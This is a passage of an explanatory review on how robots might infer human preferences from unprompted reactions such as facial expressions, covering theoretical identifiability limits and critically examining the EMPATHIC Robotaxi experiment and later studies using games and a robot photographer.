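Jeon and colleagues apply this reasoning to demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical corrections, and even the state of a room. If a carpet is pristine although the shortest path crosses it, people have probably avoided walking on it, and the robot should avoid it too. As in the carpet example, people need not intend to communicate anything for the model to apply, so it is a natural candidate for interpreting unprompted reactions. The model is still in use, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which treats human feedback as reward-rational choice.

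To apply the model to a frown, the robot needs a choice set and a grounding. The choice set might be frowning and not frowning. We can borrow the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use for deliberate reward and punishment. People judge a robot relative to what they expected of it, so reward grounds to what the robot did and punishment to what the person expected. If we treat a frown as a punishment, it would indicate that the person preferred the behaviour they expected.

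The formula can still be applied to frowns, but the assumption that people are roughly rational no longer justifies it. People switch a vacuum off because that makes it stop. If they don't know that the vacuum can see them, they have nothing to gain by frowning at it, so there is no reason to expect people who are better at getting what they want to frown more reliably. At most, the formula describes a statistical tendency to frown more at worse events. That may well be true, but it needs evidence from people's faces.

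Some reactions are closer to choices. On the behavioural ecology view, a person who grins at a guest while the vacuum circles a chair leg is trying to influence the guest. The choice model may fit this grin quite well, but the grounding should be the guest's response. A robot that grounded the grin to the vacuum's path would learn about the wrong thing. People may also adjust their expressions to a robot. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* raises the question of whether the robot's lack of response to users' feedback affected the study's results. If people give up frowning at a robot that ignores them, their frowns were partly aimed at it, and the choice model fits those frowns better.

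A person's action toward the vacuum is often easier to treat as a choice than their facial expression is. Jeon and colleagues observe that when a person can give several types of feedback, the type they choose is also informative. Someone who frowns at the vacuum but leaves it running has, in a sense, decided that turning it off isn't worth getting up for. But this inference fails if they were on the phone and couldn't get up. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options the person had when those options are unstated, and accept that their formalism won't apply to every type of feedback.

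Even deliberate choices don't always follow the usual version of the model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that when people compare two short stretches of behaviour, the difference in regret predicts their answers better than the difference in total reward. Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. A robot vacuum heading for crumbs has earned no reward yet, but people may still prefer it to one heading away. If the model misses this when people answer a direct question, it is unlikely to do better with their facial expressions.

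### Can a simpler explanation break the tie?

In the Boltzmann model, reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves their product unchanged, and so every probability too. A person who reliably chooses what they like therefore looks identical to a person with opposite tastes who reliably chooses what they hate. Users of the model exclude the second person by requiring β to be zero or more. That is reasonable when the reaction is switching off a vacuum, but when it is a smile, the robot doesn't know whether the person's pattern is reversed, and the requirement assumes that it isn't.

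Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour.

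Suppose someone switches the vacuum off every evening at eight. They may want it off. They may also want it on but always do what they want least, or have no preferences at all and switch it off mechanically. Every further evening fits all three explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so no further observation could help.

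Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this doesn't help either. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so a sensible account of a person and its opposite are about equally simple. The three accounts of the evening routine are among the simplest available. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it has to include all the particular ways people's judgement goes wrong.

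The last step is a conjecture, and the paper's arguments for it are qualitative. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest. But the reversal requires only weak assumptions about the language, and the first theorem requires none.

People work out each other's preferences every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share normative assumptions, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants money, she must think that her hand is better than his. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she must think, from his confident play, that his is better. The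 same call is therefore compatible with opposite reward functions. In practice, they add, we could calibrate our interpretation by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding, but this too relies on normative assumptions.

The theorem concerns actions, but its lesson seems to matter more for reactions. Hardly anyone consistently does what they want least, so a robot's designers can rule out the reversed account of actions and lose very little. Ruling it out for faces is riskier. People in the web-form study smiled when they were frustrated, so a person's smile may mean the opposite of approval.

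Calibration supplies the missing assumption in a fairly safe form. The robot's designers assume that an event such as winning money is good for this person, then use the person's reaction to it to learn what their expressions mean. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) try to do without known events. Their program learns both a decoder, which converts reactions into estimated rewards, and a way of acting. It looks for the pair with the largest gain in estimated reward over random actions. This gain peaks both when the decoder and the actions are right and when the decoder is reversed and the program always does the wrong thing.

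Xie and colleagues distinguish the correct pair from the reversed pair by assuming that random actions are usually wrong. If one of ten possible actions is right, random actions succeed a tenth of the time, so the correct pair gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 over random actions. The reversed pair counts wrong actions as successes, so always being wrong appears to score 1 and random actions appear to score 0.9, a gain of only 0.1. With two possible actions, both gains are 0.5, so the pairs are tied again.

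This would be hard to use in a living room because most of what a reasonably designed vacuum does is acceptable, and few owners would let it act at random until it had learned to read their expressions. The proof also assumes that the reaction depends only on whether the action was good. An owner who laughs when the vacuum gets stuck but frowns at another mistake would violate that assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes it by letting the reaction depend on the action too, but a reaction that changes because a friend has come into the room would violate even the relaxed assumption.

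### What remains unclear even with the right model

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from what someone does. Even if the robot's designers knew exactly how a person's preferences produce their behaviour, different reward functions could still lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability.

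Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which outcome the person prefers. Another change is called potential shaping. Suppose we pay an imaginary bonus whenever the vacuum enters the kitchen and take the same amount back when it leaves, adjusted for the discount γ. The bonuses cancel out over time, so the best way of acting stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both present results that, for a person who acts according to a standard model in a fixed environment, behaviour pins down the reward function only up to changes of this kind. (The second adds changes to events that never occur.)

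These theorems are about actions too, but their principle also covers reactions. If two explanations give every possible observation the same probability, no amount of data can separate them. A vacuum that is always loud when it skips crumbs can't learn from frowns which of the two the person minds. It can find out by doing one without the other. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity of reward functions inferred from actions. It is harder to find out whether a person's smiles are reversed, because trying a new behaviour of unknown value produces more smiles with the same two possible meanings.

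More data can settle other questions, but slowly. In their simulated taxi game, Cui and colleagues tested how well the inference recovers from a bad prior over the possible rankings of three events, one good and two bad. With enough data, the inference found the correct ranking from four of six starting points. The hardest starting point was a prior that gave a probability of 0.9 to the correct ranking with the two bad events swapped. They had noticed that single gestures hardly distinguished those two events, so each reaction could do little to correct the mistake.

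### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot will do much worse if its software leaves out the possibility of reversal. Suppose the person dislikes the vacuum's behaviour, has the reversed pattern, and smiles on 50 of 100 occasions. Software that assumes the usual pattern would put the probability that they like it at 0.9998, while the software that allows a 0.4 chance of reversal would stop at 0.6. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 0.5, but only the second would still give the robot reason to ask before repeating the behaviour every day.

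Skalse and Abate call a model misspecified when it differs from how people really behave, and argue that in practice some misspecification will always remain. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the inferred reward function. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In some cases the result was catastrophic, so a robot should be careful when interpreting the reaction of the person who was on the phone and couldn't switch the vacuum off. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

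A robot can catch some of these errors by checking whether any of its explanations fits what it sees. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reviews methods that flag human input the robot cannot explain, and diagnoses what the teaching left unclear to decide which questions to ask the person. In the smile example, someone who smiles on 80 of 100 occasions fits neither of the model's rates, 0.5 and 0.3, so the software should conclude that its model is wrong. But someone with the reversed pattern who dislikes the behaviour smiles half the time, as the model predicts for a person who likes it, so the check would find nothing wrong.

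## Can reactions be decoded when the experimenter knows what the person wants?

To learn what people's smiles mean, a robot needs examples of people reacting to events whose value to them is already known. In the first stage of their method, EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues set the value of each event by tying people's pay to a program's performance. They filmed people's faces as they watched the program, then trained a neural network, called a reaction mapping, to tell from the faces which events had earned them money and which had cost them money. In the second stage, a program without access to the rewards uses the mapping to estimate them from people's faces.

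### Paying people to care about a bus

In the training task, Robotaxi, a simulated bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. At each step, the bus goes straight, turns left or turns right. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. The grid starts with two of each. Whatever the bus picks up or hits disappears, and another of the same kind soon appears elsewhere.

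Each point was worth a dollar. Participants started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease the bus for each of three episodes. After every episode, the researchers added or removed chips according to the score, and at the end participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers used chips to make gains and losses more tangible. Participants also chose a vehicle before each episode, without knowing that the choice affected only its appearance. The researchers hoped that choosing would make people care more about how the vehicle performed. Everyone first drove the bus themselves in an unpaid practice session, so that their reactions would not change because they were still learning the rules.

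After each pickup or collision, the bus's software chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, rather than trying to earn as much as possible. At every step, there was a one in ten chance that it would choose again. About two times in three, the bus therefore set off towards something that would cost the observer money. The researchers included the changes of plan because they expected people to react more when the bus did something surprising.

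Because pay depended on the score, the researchers could label the recordings without asking anyone. If the bus hit a parked car, the ground-truth label for the observer's reaction was −5. By contrast, the people who taught a robot the Hokey Pokey had to say whether it had danced correctly, and some of them may have let mistakes pass. Basing the labels on pay avoids that problem, but it works only if people care more about the money than about anything else in the game. The −5 label would be wrong for someone who enjoyed watching the bus hit a parked car more than they minded losing five dollars.

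Seventeen people aged 18 to 28 took part, mostly computer science students. Thirteen had studied AI but not worked in it. Participants sat in an isolated room and knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not how the recordings would be used. Knowing they were being recorded may have made some more expressive and others more self-conscious.

### Scoring a guess with Kendall's τ

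The network's task was to rank passengers, roadblocks and parked cars by their value, using only an observer's reactions. To score a ranking, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then with no ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Three objects form three pairs, so τ can take only four values. The correct order is passenger, roadblock, parked car.

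| Guessed order, best first | Pairs right | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | 3 | 1 |
| Passenger, parked car, roadblock | 2 | 1/3 |
| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 2 | 1/3 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | 1 | −1/3 |
| Parked car, passenger, roadblock | 1 | −1/3 |
| Parked car, roadblock, passenger | 0 | −1 |

Picking one of the six orders at random scores 0 on average. Two of the errors get the same score but have very different consequences. A bus that swaps roadblocks and parked cars will still head for passengers, whereas one that swaps passengers and roadblocks will steer into roadblocks.

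### Can people do it?

Before building the network, the six authors tried the task themselves. They watched a participant's face next to a synchronised view of the game in which coloured squares hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three colours. Each author did this for one shortened episode from each of the 17 participants, which makes 51 pairs in all. These are the results, with τ also converted into the number of pairs each author put in the right order:

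| Mean τ | Pairs right, out of 51 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.569 | 40 | 0.004 |
| 0.294 | 33 | 0.059 |
| 0.255 | 32 | 0.123 |
| 0.216 | 31 | 0.185 |
| 0.098 | 28 | 0.319 |
| −0.176 | 21 | 0.179 |

The average τ was 0.209, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Five of the six authors scored above zero. Because there is a fair chance that one of six people will score well by luck, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six (a Bonferroni correction). Only the best author passed the stricter threshold of 0.0083. The sixth author's negative score could be due to luck, so there is no reason to think that this person systematically read expressions backwards.

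Cui and colleagues conclude that the reactions contain enough information to rank the objects but that people differ in how well they can use it. The best-scoring author's result supports this, though it wasn't close to perfect. Someone who always recognised the passengers but guessed which collision was worse would average a τ of 0.667.

The exercise also helped the researchers decide what the network should look for. They listed seven gestures that had helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Without seeing the game, two of the researchers then marked when each gesture began and ended in the recordings. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often about a second and a half later. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were little help. The two kinds of collision were hard to tell apart.

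### How the network turns a face into a ranking

The network's input consists of facial action units and head movements extracted from the video. To decide how much of the recording around an event to include, the researchers used an automated search to test windows between 2.8 seconds before the event and 3.6 seconds after it, the range in which most of the gestures they had marked began. The best window started at the event and included the 12 merged frames that followed. It leaves out earlier facial expressions, although people sometimes react to a crash they see coming. Only the head-movement measurements reach further back, because the software computes them from the past 50 frames. The network can't classify an event until it has the 12 frames that follow.

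The network processes the action units and the head movements separately, combines the results, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards (−5, −1 and +6). It receives no information about the bus, the map or the object, so it can't simply learn that passengers are worth 6, and other researchers could in principle use it for a different task.

During training, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss with three parts:

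L = −y · log p − λ₁ · y± · log p± + λ₂ · ‖a − o‖

In the first part, y marks the correct reward and p contains the network's three probabilities, so the loss is large when the network gives the correct reward a low probability. The second part does the same after merging −1 and −5 into a single "bad" class. As a result, the loss is larger when the network mistakes a roadblock for a passenger than when it mistakes one for a parked car. The third part is for an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts the gestures the two annotators had marked; a stands for their annotations and o for the network's predictions. The researchers added this task to help the network learn from a small dataset without memorising it. In the best version, λ₁ was 2 and λ₂ was 1.

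A single expression rarely settles the ranking, so the software combines many. It starts with equal probabilities for all six rankings and updates them after each pickup or collision:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the reaction to it. Each ranking assigns a reward to the object. In practice, the software multiplies the probability of each ranking by the probability that the network gives to that reward.

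In an invented example, the bus hits a parked car and the network uses the observer's face to assign probabilities of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. Two of the six rankings value parked cars at −5, and the probability of each rises from 0.167 to 0.25. The two that value parked cars at −1 fall to 0.15 each, and the two that value them at +6 fall to 0.10 each. If the bus then picks up a passenger and the network assigns 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5, the correct ranking rises to 0.35 and the next most likely rankings are at 0.21 each. After a whole episode, the software chooses the ranking with the highest probability.

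This rule can fail badly if the network treats smiles as a good sign and the person smiles at everything. Every event would then look like a gain, so the software would infer that the person most values whatever the bus has hit most often. A bus that was learning as it drove would then hit more of it, and the person's smiles would not correct the error.

### What the network could not learn

The full network made better predictions on average than versions without the gesture task, without head movements or without action units. The researchers also trained a network directly on the video images, without first extracting any measurements. It learned only how common each reward was. They suspect that they had not tuned it enough and that it may have needed more data, so its failure is only weak evidence that the approach wouldn't work with a larger dataset.

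The network that worked was trained only on events that scored points, but the bus scores none at most steps. Cui and colleagues also tried to judge every step from the observer's face, for example by predicting whether the bus had just made the best possible move or how much reward it could expect after that move. In every attempt, the networks fitted the training data better and better, but on new data they never did better than always predicting the average.

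The researchers attribute the problem to timing. Consecutive steps have almost the same stretch of video but may have different labels, because turning left can be correct at one step and wrong at the next. Scoring events are usually further apart, so this affects them less. If so, a robot vacuum might be able to use a frown to detect that missing the crumbs was bad, but not to identify which of its last ten turns caused it to miss them.

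### Three tests

In the first test, the researchers trained the network on all but one episode from each of the 17 participants, then tested it on the episodes left out. Its rankings were significantly better than random ones (p = 0.0024). A version trained without the gesture task also did better than chance (p = 0.0207), so the method can work without anyone marking gestures by hand.

The researchers also ran the network on the episodes they had tried to interpret themselves. It mostly failed on the participants who had puzzled them and succeeded on those they had read easily, so the difficulty seems to come largely from the participants' facial expressions rather than from the method. A larger network might not help much with someone who hardly reacts, or who reacts to a gain and a loss in the same way.

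In the second test, the bus learned live from ten people whose faces the network had never seen. After each reaction, the software updated the probability of each ranking and drove the bus according to the most probable one. The bus earned more than a randomly driven one in nine of the ten sessions, and significantly more in eight. In seven sessions, the software ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that leads to optimal behaviour, presumably one of the two that put passengers first. Picking a ranking at random would succeed a third of the time, and would have about a 2% chance of succeeding in seven or more of ten sessions.

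The result is promising, but the software rarely reached a firm conclusion. In only three sessions, it settled firmly on the two rankings with passengers first. It had little evidence to distinguish between those two, because a bus that collects only passengers gets no further reactions to collisions. The difference matters little while passengers are easy to reach, since both rankings send the bus to them, but it would matter if the only way to a passenger led through either a roadblock or a parked car.

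The live test was also less controlled than the researchers had planned. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. The friends were not paid and didn't practise driving the bus first. Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of pay and practice made the results worse. That is plausible, but recruiting friends and testing at home may also have improved the results, since friends may want a researcher's bus to do well and may react more freely at home than a student does in a laboratory.

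The third test used a real robot arm that sorted rubbish. The researchers recorded eight movements, each lasting less than 20 seconds, by guiding the arm by hand. Fourteen of the original participants then each watched the arm make seven of these movements. Participants earned $2 when the arm put a can into the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers adapted the network they had trained on Robotaxi to score how positive each participant looked, then averaged the scores for each movement over all the participants who saw it.

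Ranking the eight movements by these averages matched their actual value fairly well (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The three highest-scoring movements all involved a can. At least one result was clearly odd, since a movement with a yellow can came sixth, behind a red bottle and a brown box. The scores were also close together, between 0.045 and 0.163, so a few different reactions might have changed the order. This τ compares eight movements, while the one for Robotaxi compares three objects, so 0.70 does not mean that the network did better than the best author did on Robotaxi.

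Averaging over a group removes much of the variation between people. A household robot usually learns from one person, or perhaps a family, so it can't average over fourteen observers who all want the same thing. The test is therefore better evidence about ranking a robot's movements from a group's faces than from one owner's face.

The live test used new people on the original task, and the sorting test used the original participants on a new task. None of the three tests combined new people with a new task, as would happen with a robot sold with a ready-made reaction mapping.

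### What might the network have learned?

Every participant earned money from passengers and lost it in collisions. The most natural interpretation is that the network learned what people look like when they gain or lose something they care about, but it could instead have learned to recognise reactions to collisions themselves, which may startle or amuse people whether or not they cost them money.

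The live test can't rule this out. The friends had no money at stake, and the bus still learned from their faces. They may have wanted it to do well anyway, or they may have just reacted to the crashes. Paying half the participants when the bus hit a roadblock, and fining them when it picked up a passenger, would have separated the two explanations. If the network still ranked roadblocks first for that half, it would have to be inferring how much they valued each event.

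The sorting test is better evidence on this point because nothing crashes. The arm puts either a can or a box into the recycling bin, and the main difference for the observer is how much each item is worth. But people might also react to the box because putting it there looks like a mistake, even if it cost them nothing. In both tasks, the pay rewarded behaviour most people would have considered right anyway.

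The experiment also removed several ambiguities that make reactions hard to interpret outside the laboratory. Participants were alone, so they had no friends to smile at, and they had nothing to do but watch, so a frown was unlikely to be about an email. They weren't driving, so they couldn't be annoyed at their own driving. The software had the exact time of each pickup or collision and examined the face only then. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in real settings are often busy with their own tasks, and that a robot would first have to determine whether a reaction concerned it at all. The experiment still left open whether a reaction was positive or negative and how strongly each person expressed it.

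All three tests compared the method with chance, which is a low bar. That comparison can show whether faces contain any usable information, but a robot's owner would also want to know whether the method beats simpler ones. The network might not do much better than a rule that counts nods as good and frowns as bad. In Robotaxi, pressing an approval button once, at the first passenger, would have given the bus nearly all the information it needed. Reading faces is worth the effort mainly if people won't press such a button, and the experiment did not examine whether they would.

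A small prize could replace pay when calibrating a robot vacuum. A new owner might play a short game for the prize while the robot learns how they look when they win and lose. EMPATHIC allows a separate mapping for each person, and the researchers expect training on particular people to improve the results. They did not test this, because they trained one mapping for everyone.

The results make it likely that the faces of attentive people with something at stake contain some information about whether an event was good or bad for them. The evidence that software can tell how bad it was is much weaker. The first test had 17 people and the second had ten, so even the main result could be considerably smaller in a larger group. The researchers also chose what the participants would want, so the network did not have to infer people's own preferences.

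### Since 2020

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiment with faces, including in 2025 and 2026. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same three tests with the same numbers. Other researchers can request the recordings for non-commercial research through *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and could test simpler rules or newer networks on the same faces. But these recordings can't show whether the results hold for older people, or for people who don't study computer science.

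Related work has mostly changed either what people are asked to do or what the sensors measure. In *Teaching Drones on the Fly* (2022), people used facial expressions to teach a drone which action should follow which command. The researchers knew which action each person was trying to teach, so they could check whether the emotions their software detected matched the correct feedback. The first results suggest that the approach is feasible. But the users were deliberately steering what the drone learned, so their expressions were more like presses of an approval button than the reactions of someone who is only watching.

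*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) is a closer parallel to Robotaxi. In this study, 25 people watched or controlled programs in three simulated tasks: moving an object with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and playing Flappy Bird. The researchers made the programs switch to worse actions with a set probability, so they knew how well the programs were performing without asking. They measured the brain's blood-flow response with infrared light instead of filming faces, and told those who watched to reflect on how the program was doing. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* goes further towards learning a task. Its simulated robot used EEG signals as feedback and, for several participants, eventually did about as well as one with a detailed, hand-written reward function. We can't tell from either result whether a camera would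 have been enough.

EMPATHIC has also influenced research that uses more than faces. Candon told AIhub that a lab mate's work on the framework helped draw her to implicit feedback. Her work so far involves one person and one robot, but she hopes to extend it to groups, where a robot might also learn from how people react to each other.

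## Can reactions reveal a preference that only the person knows?

Cui and colleagues knew which outcomes their observers wanted because they paid the observers for those outcomes. The owner of a robot vacuum may prefer clean floors to quiet without being paid to, so there is no score for checking what the owner's frown meant. To test whether reactions reveal preferences that people already have, researchers need ground-truth labels from another source. They can ask the people who reacted, or ask outsiders to watch the recordings and judge.

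People know their own preferences best, but their answers still contain errors. An owner who is asked on Sunday how the vacuum did on Tuesday will probably report a general impression. Some people give polite answers, and some let a mistake pass to get on with things, as may have happened in the Hokey Pokey study. Answering each question also takes attention, which reading faces is supposed to save.

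Outside raters can replay a recording as often as they like, but they have to guess what the person thought. *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Tsoi and colleagues in which people who had interacted with a simulated robot judged it differently from people who only watched recordings. Raters can also misread a face in the same way software does. If they mistake frustrated smiles for delighted ones, a reaction mapping trained on their labels will learn the mistake, and a test against the same labels won't reveal it.

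### Early help or late help?

Candon and colleagues asked participants about their own preferences. In their online version of Space Invaders, the player's and the program's spaceships start on opposite halves of the screen. Every participant played one game with each of two versions of the program. One version, the early helper, crossed to the player's half twice while enemies remained on its own half. The other, the late helper, crossed only after clearing its own half.

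It isn't obvious which helper is better, because early help could save a struggling player or get in the way of a good one. The researchers did not encourage participants to cooperate or compete with the program, or ask them to be expressive. Participants knew, however, that their webcams were recording them, and had agreed to let the researchers publish the images.

The researchers recruited 360 people and kept 194. They excluded anyone who asked to withdraw, had a poor internet connection or appeared in too little of the webcam footage. These exclusions are reasonable, but they removed almost half the sample, and a household robot would have to work in bad lighting and with people who walk out of view. The remaining participants were 27 years old on average, and 78% were women.

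At the end, participants said which helper they preferred, and these answers were used as the labels. The late helper was preferred by 116 people (60%) and the early one by 50 (26%), while 28 (14%) had no preference. Because people disagreed about the same two helpers, the software had to work out who liked which. That makes this a better test of learning a preference than Robotaxi, where everyone wanted the same thing and software could succeed by learning which events people in general like.

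To do so, it could use game logs, surveys about the game and the helper that participants had filled in after each game, and details such as age, personality and how often each person played video games. It could also use 59 numbers per game that OpenFace extracted from the webcam videos. These numbers measured the average, peak and variation in the activity of each of 17 facial action units, and how much the head and gaze moved.

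Summarising a whole game in 59 numbers discards nearly all information about what each expression was a reaction to. Some versions of the data recover a little of this information by separating the helper's visits to the player's half from the rest of the game, but a grimace during a visit may still be a reaction to a bullet. Candon told Robohub about a similar case, in which one player's reaction, seen in context, showed only that she was confused about what had just happened to her. Candon would want software to filter out such reactions.

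### What the F1 score measures

Because 60% of the participants preferred the late helper, a program could be right 60% of the time by answering "late" for everyone. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the program's "early" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of people who really preferred early help that the program finds. Then

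F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a program answers "early" for 40 people, including 25 of the 50 people who preferred the early helper. Its precision is 25/40 = 0.625, its recall is 25/50 = 0.5, and its F1 score for "early" is 0.56. The researchers calculated F1 separately for "early", "late" and "no preference" and averaged the three. A program that always answers "late" scores 0.75 for "late" but 0 for the other two, so its average is 0.25. Guessing at random in proportion to the real split gives an average of 0.33.

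The researchers tried four standard types of classifier. A support vector machine looks for a boundary that separates the groups. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A multi-layer perceptron is a simple neural network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the answer of the most similar people. Each classifier learned from 193 participants and predicted the preference of the one left out, and the researchers repeated this for everyone. These are the best scores for each:

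| Classifier | Survey answers | Survey answers and reactions | With game data, personal details or both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding reactions improved three classifiers but made the fourth, nearest neighbours, worse. The researchers suspect this happened because reactions vary so much between people, and because 59 extra numbers per game are a lot for a method that has only 193 people to compare with. The highest score, 0.60, came from a support vector machine that used survey answers, reactions and game data.

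### How much did the reactions add?

Candon and colleagues conclude that nonverbal reactions can help predict what people want from a program. The scores fit that conclusion but are weaker evidence for it than they appear to be in the table.

Every classifier used the survey answers, so the study doesn't show how well a robot would do if it watched people's reactions without asking them anything. One survey question was also nearly the same as the label. After each game, participants said whether they liked the helper's behaviour, and the difference between their two answers should come close to a stated preference. In one of the random forests, liking the helper's behaviour was the most important input and finding the helper annoying was second. Two combinations of facial measurements ranked fourth and fifth. One of these mainly measured blinking in the game with the late helper, which may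 have more to do with how hard people were concentrating than with what they thought of the helper.

The overlap between survey and label also counts in favour of reactions, because it is hard to improve on an answer that nearly reveals the preference. But it's strange that the classifiers scored only about 0.5 with that answer available. Perhaps they had too few examples to learn from, especially of people with no preference. Or perhaps people's final choices were somewhat arbitrary, or they judged the second game differently because they could compare it with the first. If so, the labels are noisy, and even a perfect reader of faces couldn't score close to 1.

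A more serious problem is that the researchers reported the best of many attempts. They had four versions of the survey answers (two sets, each presented in two ways) and twenty versions of the reactions (four presentations, each with the full set of measurements or one of four compressed sets). If they tried every combination, the score for survey answers alone is the best of four, and the score with reactions added is the best of 80. Suppose the reactions contained no information and the scores varied only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 80 would still beat the best of four by about 0.03 on average, which is as much as the random forest and the perceptron gained.

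The real effect of having more attempts could be smaller, since the versions overlap and useless measurements often make a classifier worse. The researchers also chose the classifiers' settings using only survey answers, which puts the versions with reactions at a disadvantage. But the main text reports no significance tests for the improvements, and such small improvements are hard to detect with 194 people, since an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A simple check would be to give each player someone else's facial measurements and see whether the score still rises.

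It is also unclear why context helped. Candon and colleagues recommend combining reactions with context, and the scores rose when they added game data or personal details. But they did not test survey answers and game data without reactions. The game data may have helped the classifier interpret people's faces, or it may have predicted preferences directly. For example, people who lost all their lives early may have preferred the helper that came sooner.

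A robot's designer would also want to know how many people get the helper they want. Always helping late would suit the 60% who preferred late help and presumably the 14% who didn't mind, even though this rule's F1 score is only 0.25. The main text gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether even the best classifier would satisfy more people than this rule.

### Asking people to rate their own recordings

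Software can learn very little from one preference per person. Self-annotation yields many labels from each person, because participants rate the robot's behaviour piece by piece. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues tested self-annotation with Shutter, a small desktop robot with a screen for a face and a camera on top, which acted as a portrait photographer. (Shutter also appears in one of the two later REACT datasets.) They recruited 46 people and analysed data from 40, most of them university students.

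Shutter took six photos of each person, in two sessions of three. Before each photo it performed four actions, such as centring the person's face, turning its camera away, telling a joke or telling the person to smile. It chose the actions partly at random, so some made little sense. Participants then watched videos of the session and rated each action from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment.

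Separate ratings are useful because a reaction can be about any of these qualities. If Shutter turns away just before taking a photo, a person may laugh and still think it is a terrible photographer. Turning such ratings into a reward function would also require knowing how much the person cares about entertainment compared with a good photo, which the study did not estimate.

The researchers compared collecting ratings after each photo with collecting them at the end of a session. Participants found it easier to remember what had happened when they rated the actions after each photo, rating the difficulty of remembering at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 when they waited until the end. Rating after each photo also seemed to disrupt the session slightly more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). People who rated all actions for skill, then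 all for appropriateness, then all for entertainment took about 50% longer than those who gave each action its three ratings at once.

But easier rating did not measurably improve the labels. The researchers trained separate models on the ratings from each procedure and found no significant differences in accuracy. With only 20 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference.

They also checked whether participants were consistent by comparing the sum of their ratings for individual actions with a short survey about Shutter's overall performance, which they filled in after each photo. The two correlated at between 0.63 and 0.68. That is fairly consistent, but both sets of answers came from the same person within the same hour, so someone too polite to criticise a robot could give answers that agree and are both wrong. Participants may also have watched the robot more critically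 because they knew they would have to rate it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict each rating from the person's face, head and gaze, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. For photographic skill, its predictions were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always predicting the average rating. For appropriateness and entertainment, its predictions were not significantly better than that.

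Even the result for skill may not come from people's faces. The network also received the name of the action Shutter had just performed, but none of the three guessing methods used for comparison did. Most people would probably call it bad photography to point the camera away from the subject, so a program could predict a low rating from the action alone, without any data about the person's reaction. The action also helps in interpreting reactions, because a smile reveals little if the robot has just said "smile". Testing a network that received the action but no data about the person would have separated the two effects.

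### Watching the person or watching the robot?

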